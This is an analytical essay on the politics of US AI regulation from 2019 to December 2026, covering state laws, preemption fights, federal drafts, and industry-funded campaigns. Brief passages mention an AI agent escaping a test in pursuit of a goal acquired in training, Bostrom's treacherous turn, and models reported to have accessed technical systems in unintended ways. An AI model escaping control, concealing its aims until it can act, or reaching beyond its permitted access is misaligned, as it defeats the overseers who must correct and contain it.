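Before July 1962, few voters were following the drug bill, and opponents could weaken it in a private meeting. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called this kind of policymaking "quiet politics". In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters were not paying attention. The managers had expertise that politicians and journalists lacked, lobbied steadily, and often sat on the committees that wrote the rules. When an issue became prominent, politicians had more to gain by opposing the managers.

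Voters' concern about AI therefore gives them little protection when the issue has low salience. Most may tell a pollster that they want strict AI rules, but a legislator who weakens a definition in committee will lose few votes if hardly any voters notice. AI companies will notice the change, because the definition may determine whether the law covers their products. High salience makes a quiet concession to business riskier for the politician, though business may still win.

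Organised interests sometimes want more regulation. In 2019 Idaho's legislature unanimously passed a law requiring public access to information about the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), found that the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. The algorithms threatened these insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail. The public may have gained from the openness, but this history is poor evidence that public fear of AI produced the law.

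Politicians may also lead opinion instead of following it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz examined repeated surveys of the same people. He found that voters often kept supporting a politician they already liked and adopted that politician's position. If this happens with AI, a poll that seems to show public pressure on a president may partly reflect the president's own influence.

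Wlezien found that the public responded to spending decisions and not just to which party held the presidency, but he thought people were more likely to take cues from the president's party on issues they knew less about. AI regulation could easily be one of those issues. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that cues have limits. Most Republicans still wanted stricter regulation a month after Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Fewer Republicans than Democrats wanted it, which could come from Trump's influence or from Republicans' older distrust of regulation. To tell which, pollsters would need to question the same Republicans before and after a leader they trust takes a clear position.

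### Early AI policy in Washington and the states

AI policy can be used to test what governments do before the public is alarmed. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Schiff labelled each paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. He classed events and statistics about the economy, technical progress or military competition as "traditional", and protests, scandals and disasters that raised social or ethical concerns as "transformative".

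Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional focusing event, while only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of all the focusing events mentioned were traditional. The documents mentioned few of the period's many scandals, which included wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars. The most common "problem" they raised was the need to realise AI's benefits. This was AI's policy image in much of the federal government, meaning the mix of facts and feelings through which officials commonly understood it. Policy images can change greatly. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments once valued for its jobs and tax revenue and later treated as the cause of an epidemic.

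Officials wrote about ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. The documents often treated public trust as a way to get more people to adopt AI. Only 13 mentioned public opinion as something of interest. Schiff suggests that technical fixes for privacy or bias were easier to turn into policy than proposals to reduce inequality, which went beyond what policymakers would accept.

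The study provides less evidence about catastrophic risk than the 96% figure might suggest, because Schiff classed experts' warnings as traditional events. He notes that warnings by people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. He also coded the documents alone, and nearly all of them came from the executive branch, while members of Congress may have paid more attention to scandals. Still, the finding fits Birkland's caution, since harmful events occurred and had little visible effect on the official agenda.

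State legislators had room to cooperate because the parties had not settled their positions on AI. In a survey that Jacobson and colleagues ran in late 2021 and early 2022, 65% of state legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did disagree about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats favouring formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, so these percentages are rough.

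Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a party fight: how its sponsors define the problem, how forceful its remedy is, who testifies, and which existing policy area it falls into. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers that use AI in job interviews to notify applicants and get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurers and civil rights groups testified on opposite sides. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition in schools as well as by the police won some Republican votes, and academics were the largest group of witnesses.

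Sponsors can use this knowledge to choose the policy area in which they present a bill, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Idaho's bill, for example, began as a measure against racial bias and passed as one about transparency, but the final version no longer required anyone to show that the algorithms were free of bias.

The researchers think this early chance for cooperation narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed, AI companies coordinated their lobbying more, and bills went from requiring notices to imposing stronger rules. They studied only bills that became law, so they could not tell how often party conflict had stopped one. Their findings also suggest that loss of control might divide the parties less than discrimination does because it is a new problem not associated with either party. The remedies could still divide them, because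 licensing or stopping a dangerous model requires the kind of government power that Republican legislators tend to resist.

### The debate over warning shots

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe expect, or even hope, that a "warning shot" will come first, meaning a limited harmful incident that might persuade people of a larger danger. The hope is reasonable on Kingdon's model, because safety proposals lack a recognised problem and an incident could provide one. The drug laws and the Oil Pollution Act show that a disaster can end a deadlock after years of argument have failed to.

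Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that such warning shots probably would not change much. He pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people but did not lead governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or transmissible to study them. Whether such research played any part in the pandemic is disputed, but the pandemic showed how much harm a new virus could do. In May 2025 Trump did order a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. The order took five years and a change of president, which partly supports Soares, but it also suggests that an event can affect policy long after the first chance to act has passed.

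An incident is more likely to lead to good law if people can agree on its cause. After the elixir deaths, the solvent was clearly the cause, and a safety check before sale was an obvious remedy. The cause of an AI incident may be much harder to identify. For example, if an agent escapes from a test because of a goal it acquired in training, a law requiring stronger sandboxes would leave the main danger in place.

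Bad law becomes more likely when the only proposals available address a problem other than the one that caused the alarm. Policy entrepreneurs attach the solutions they already have to the new crisis, as Kefauver did. After an AI attack, the people with a bill ready might want broader surveillance, a ban on foreign models or protection for established companies. Legislators may also give more money to existing agencies. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence that a government has learned from a disaster, because many such laws reinforce existing arrangements without anyone examining whether they work.

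Even a widely publicised incident can also fail to produce a law. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. AI was less polarised than guns in 2026, but rival explanations of the Hugging Face hack appeared quickly, and legislators had no agreed proposal on frontier AI to pass in response.

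Another difficulty is that a small incident is easy to dismiss, while one large enough to persuade everybody might kill many people or, in the worst case, leave nobody able to respond. Bostrom's treacherous turn would give no warning. A medium-sized incident could make later action harder if it led to a weak law. Voters who heard that Congress had "dealt with" AI might demand less further action, as the thermostatic model predicts, and politicians could treat the problem as fixed.

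People who want to reduce AI risk can prepare for an incident without relying on one. They can draft bills, test them with officials from both parties and settle disputes over jurisdiction. They can also agree on which kinds of incident would justify which rules before anyone knows whose product will be involved.

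## AI legislation after ChatGPT and in 2026

AI has drawn unusual political attention in the United States twice since 2022. The first wave began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and faded during 2024, and the second built through 2025 and peaked in September 2026. Legislators had few proposals ready when ChatGPT came out, and the main federal result was an executive order that the next president revoked. By 2026 they had many proposals, some of which resembled state laws, but the leaders who controlled Congress and the White House did not want to pass them.

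### ChatGPT and the open letters

ChatGPT changed people's perception of AI largely by letting them use it. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million users in two months. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangerous technologies, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. The companies did not pause their training.

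On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, so opponents could no longer say that only people outside the industry feared this risk.

It is hard to tell how much the letters changed public opinion. The Reuters poll in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to civilisation came out about two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused that result. The pause letter may have contributed to it, but so may ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the news coverage of both.

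The letters presented politicians with a problem but did not include draft legislation. The pause letter listed policies such as outside audits, legal liability and public money for safety research, which still had to be written into a bill. The extinction statement recommended no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it, but it gave legislators nothing to vote on.

### Biden's order and the Senate forums

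President Joe Biden acted without waiting for Congress. In July 2023 his administration got seven AI companies to promise to test new models for safety before releasing them, and on 30 October he signed an executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands of companies for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results. No known model had been trained with that much computing yet. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models.

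Public alarm probably encouraged Biden to issue the order, but his own impressions seem to have mattered too. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. A president can issue or revoke such an order without Congress, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

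In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and other guests briefed senators. The report that followed focused on new funding for AI. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed, despite bipartisan support. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) partly blames the private meetings, which left journalists and voters with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

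Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, since they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 objecting to the private format. But their account fits Culpepper's finding that business does better when voters are not paying attention. Public hearings might have helped some of the bills, but Republicans controlled the House, so neither party could have passed a law alone.

### The veto in California

California came closer than Congress to enacting a strict AI law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, although OpenAI,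 Google and Meta opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. In the same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including bills on sexual deepfakes and deceptive election advertising. Those bills dealt with harms that already had victims, and the largest AI developers had less reason to fight them.

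Newsom's objection has some merit, because a specialised model trained on biological data can be both dangerous and cheap. But this is a reason to add such models to the law, and it doesn't clearly justify leaving out the largest ones. His veto also shows that one official can stop a bill that passed with large majorities. The same could happen to a federal AI bill in 2027.

### Was the first window too small?

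By the end of 2024, two years of campaigning for AI safety had produced little binding law. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He thinks the timing was bad because the most serious dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes its users' control, had mostly not appeared yet. To justify strict rules, campaigners had to describe these dangers vividly, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and news reports. When evidence suggested that existing models gave little help with biological weapons, the campaigners who had stressed this risk lost credibility.

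Rules against future dangers also create paperwork for companies immediately, without noticeably improving anyone's life in the next few years. Leicht argues that this makes such rules unpopular and helps opponents organise. Many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time because they would already know each other and which arguments worked.

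Campaigners' allies also caused them problems. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs by slowing AI down. When campaigners instead supported testing rules that AI companies also liked, other critics accused them of helping the industry write its own regulations.

Leicht would have put more effort into institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which attracted less opposition and could advise politicians when the next policy window opened. He admits that this approach is less attractive to people who expect AI to become dangerous without warning. On their view, the first window might have been the only one, so campaigners should have asked for more.

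Later events support Leicht's view of institutions. Trump revoked Biden's order, but the AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it was making voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for national security risks, according to National Law Review. Leicht also expected medium-sized harms to eventually raise awareness without campaigners' help, as the hacking incidents of 2026 did among politicians.

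His view that the early push for regulation did lasting damage looks weaker, because the failed bill seems to have started the process that led to a later law. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and Wiener used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

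California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI safety law.

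The initiative of state politicians explains the California and New York laws better than a surge of public alarm does. No AI disaster happened shortly before the laws passed, and few Americans considered AI a top priority at the time. Both states had Democratic governors and legislatures, and sponsors who worked on their bills for months or years. General public concern may have made the bills politically safer for the governors to sign.

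These were a small part of what states were doing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many technology companies would prefer a single national standard. They can get one through preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

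In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to a budget bill, a type of bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced the vote.

Senators opposed the freeze less strongly than the margin suggests. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. The vote is also weak evidence of fear of catastrophe. The freeze failed because it united groups with different objections. Republican governors did not want to lose power over their own laws, and other opponents wanted to protect children, workers and musicians.

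Republican leaders soon tried again. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new preemption language in November, but Congress did not pass that either. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Lau and colleagues noted that the order drew opposition from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order cannot block states.

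Trump's order had limited effect. Five months later the task force existed, but National Law Review found that the Commerce Department's evaluation and two related efforts by other agencies had stalled. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and its governor signed it even though the technology trade group had asked for a veto.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which had been one of the strictest state AI laws. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, well before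 Trump returned to office.

Congress passed one targeted AI measure in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It had strong support in both parties. Like the California bills that Newsom signed in 2024, it dealt with an obvious harm to identifiable people and did not restrict how companies build AI models.

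### Claude Mythos Preview and the federal draft

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. National Law Review reported that by early May the White House was considering whether to require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, compared the idea to the FDA's review of new drugs. Such a requirement would go further than SB 1047, which would not have required the government's permission to release a model.

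The prospect of cyberattacks explains this interest better than public opinion does. Few Americans put AI among their top priorities even in August, so voters were probably not demanding a clearance system in May. Officials also could worry about a model that finds flaws in banks' or power companies' software even if they accepted no claim about human extinction. A president who opposed AI regulation could present such a review as a national security measure.

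On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the order as a retreat from stricter oversight.

Two days later, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether the developers were following their plans, and violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give the Center for AI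 Standards and Innovation a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

Much of this came from the states. California's SB 53, for example, uses the same revenue threshold and the same figures for deaths and damage. The outside audits went further than SB 53. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

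Preemption divided the groups that wanted stronger rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their objection is strongest if Congress is slow to update its rules, because new dangers could appear while states have to wait. But without preemption, Republicans and AI companies would have had less reason to accept the audits.

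In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Its preemption is also narrower, applying to new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. So by the time most of the public heard about rogue AI agents, Congress had a detailed proposal with sponsors from both parties, which it had lacked in 2023.

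### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had done research at the two companies for three years. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

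Coxon's main claim, about what AI developers believe, was not new, and employees had left both companies over safety before. But his warning came after a summer of hacking incidents, and two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported a broader reaction than after earlier warnings, including from legislators who rarely spoke forcefully about AI.

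Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ted Lieu promoted one that would require a "kill switch". But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also cites a senior Democrat who said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Leicht described this risk, though in this case the warning also persuaded many legislators.

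Coxon's resignation clearly increased attention, but the main proposals predated it. Senate majority leader John Thune had said in July that he was working on a bill to address catastrophic risks from AI. California enacted a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had finished its session in August, so the resignation could at most have affected the governor's decision to sign it.

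In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a plan that would have given AI developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those precautions and sent government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge such decisions in federal court. The plan would also have overridden some state laws.

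Republican leaders did not treat AI legislation as urgent. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House had only a few working days left before the election. Some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, while others already described AI as a task for 2027.

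John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The companies, not the government, would have controlled the switch. He said in Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that a broader bill would be impossible before the midterms. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had also stalled by 29 September.

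In Kingdon's terms, the problem was prominent and legislators had several proposals, but they had not settled on one, and the politics were unfavourable. A president who supported regulation might have forced them to choose, as Kennedy did with the drug bill in 1962. Trump opposed regulation, so legislators had little reason to make difficult concessions on a bill he would probably not sign.

### The White House accord

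On the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent evaluator, and let a board committee oversee the results. The agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", created no legal duties.

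Public alarm plausibly helped produce the accord. Trump had dismissed the issue as a hoax two weeks earlier, and midterm elections were five weeks away. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The hacking incidents also shaped the accord's terms. Companies are supposed to make sure that their models do not access technical systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Three of the signatories had disclosed such cases.

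Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously agreed to them. Biden had likewise obtained voluntary promises within months of the 2023 letters. Presidents of both parties seem to turn to such agreements early because they can announce them quickly and do not need Congress.

The text of the voluntary accord left open whether it would be a step towards law or a substitute for it, allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed six days after the accord, majorities of both parties' voters still wanted stricter regulation.

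### The position in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House, where a few seats are undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
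|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers assume that every member votes. Four Republican senators might be easy to find, since several have sponsored AI safety bills. An override would be much harder, because some Republicans who like a bill would refuse to vote against their president.

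Democrats probably did not win power because of fear of AI, but a party elected because of grocery prices can still use its majority to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats plan bills on electricity costs, independent testing and companies' liability for harm.

House members have not agreed on one plan. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a rival bill that would require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland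 Security order a model shut down. Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, want to ban superintelligence.

Trahan's change makes her bill more attractive to safety groups and to Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it removes most of what technology companies and many Republicans hoped to gain. To become law, any bill needs at least four Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. A bill that some Democrats dislike may therefore have a better chance of passing into law than one they can all support.

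Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Incoming committee leaders have resisted a special House panel. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee. AP reported on 4 December that legislators had not decided who should write the bill or whether federal rules should override state laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents. The caucus can coordinate but, unlike a committee, cannot advance a bill to the floor.

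Trump promised on 20 November to veto Democratic legislation, but said Democrats might avoid this by working with him (Cyprus Mail, *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him*, 2026). He mentioned healthcare as an area for compromise, and AI could be another. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, called it one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Sanders has not given up on Trump, telling McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he "changes his mind every day".

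A deal could build on the national framework that the White House asked Congress for in March, which would protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with it, though they could then struggle to convince voters that the bills dealt with all their concerns. None of the framework's five aims would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

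Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defence act. Trump could still veto it, but he would be rejecting military funding as well. In early December, members of both parties were trying to use that year's defence bill to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. If the limits pass, worry about China and espionage will explain them better than fear of rogue AI.

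Even without new laws, committee chairs can demand documents and make AI executives testify under oath. Hearings could keep AI in the news and reveal incidents that companies have not disclosed. They could also prepare legislators for a crisis. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments, and Trump can't veto state laws. Some of the pressure also comes from Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. He thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders, but he opposes even a temporary ban on state rules, saying on 1 December that "three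 years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

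## Campaigns to make AI look beneficial or dangerous

Money from the AI industry helped dozens of the legislators who take office in January 2027. Two networks of political groups spent a combined $117 million or more on the midterms. AI investors and the president of OpenAI largely fund one network, and Anthropic is the main funder of the other. Both wanted to influence the rules on AI, but most of their election ads did not mention AI and so could do little to change AI's image. Other campaigns tried to change what people think of AI through issue ads, sponsored videos and paid influencers.

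### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed its launch in August 2025, when it promised $100 million for politicians friendly to AI. By October 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI.

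The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). The rest may have gone to affiliated groups or been pledged but not paid. Pledges can fall through, as a second $25 million pledge from the Brockmans did.

Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who led the banking committee. Their ads avoided the subject of crypto, but legislators noticed who had paid for them. Doug Calidas, of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said both parties were scared of AI companies doing the same.

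Leading the Future funds American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, so each can tailor its messages to its own party's voters. American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers had collected more than 175 ads funded by AI money, and that most of the ads did not discuss AI. Groups on both sides ran such ads. ArcaMax (2026) reported that an ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by the rival network, repeated Trump's promise that she "will never let you down".

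It makes sense for the industry to leave AI out of its ads, because mentioning it would remind voters of a subject on which most of them want stricter rules. Brockman said he wanted to help the few politicians who support AI "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Groups that want stricter rules have less reason to avoid the subject, but they may do so because voters care more about other issues, so an ad about living costs or Trump probably wins more votes.

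### Advertising AI to the public

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, advertises about AI itself and does not have to name its donors. When it launched in October 2025, the network's leaders promised to highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A month later, it began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported. TechNet, an association of technology executives, has run a $25 million campaign on how AI improves lives and helps the economy.

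Build American AI also wanted to show that ordinary people agreed with it, and said that more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters had signed up. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar each. The ads asked people to help American AI "beat China" by entering their contact details. The supporters are probably real, but someone who signs up through an ad may never think about AI policy again.

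Some of its messages did not look like advertising. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign because an agency tried to recruit her.

Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then traced several anonymous accounts on X to Build American AI, which admitted that an outside vendor was behind them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Two of the accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", appeared to be on opposite sides. "John Doomer" said that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and posted a picture of an assault rifle, which made people who warn about AI look unhinged, whether or not the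 vendor intended it. It is unclear how much Build American AI knew about the vendor's posts.

By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was planning a campaign about data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the campaign would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with the message that the country could build AI infrastructure while protecting families and the environment. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that in November Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio and Rebecca Cooke won in Wisconsin, both after campaigning on unease about data centres.

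The ads did not win over the public. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. But the data-centre campaign had only about two months to take effect, and opinion of AI might have been more negative without it. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar towns that did and did not see the ads.

### Public First and the safety groups

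Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. It wants frontier AI companies to disclose more about their models, supports export limits on advanced chips and opposes preemption of state laws.

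Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026. By September Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). HR NEWS, citing The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because Anthropic's money can cover other costs and free up other donations for campaigns.

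Public First presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", a slogan from which voters would probably not have guessed who funded it. Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion.

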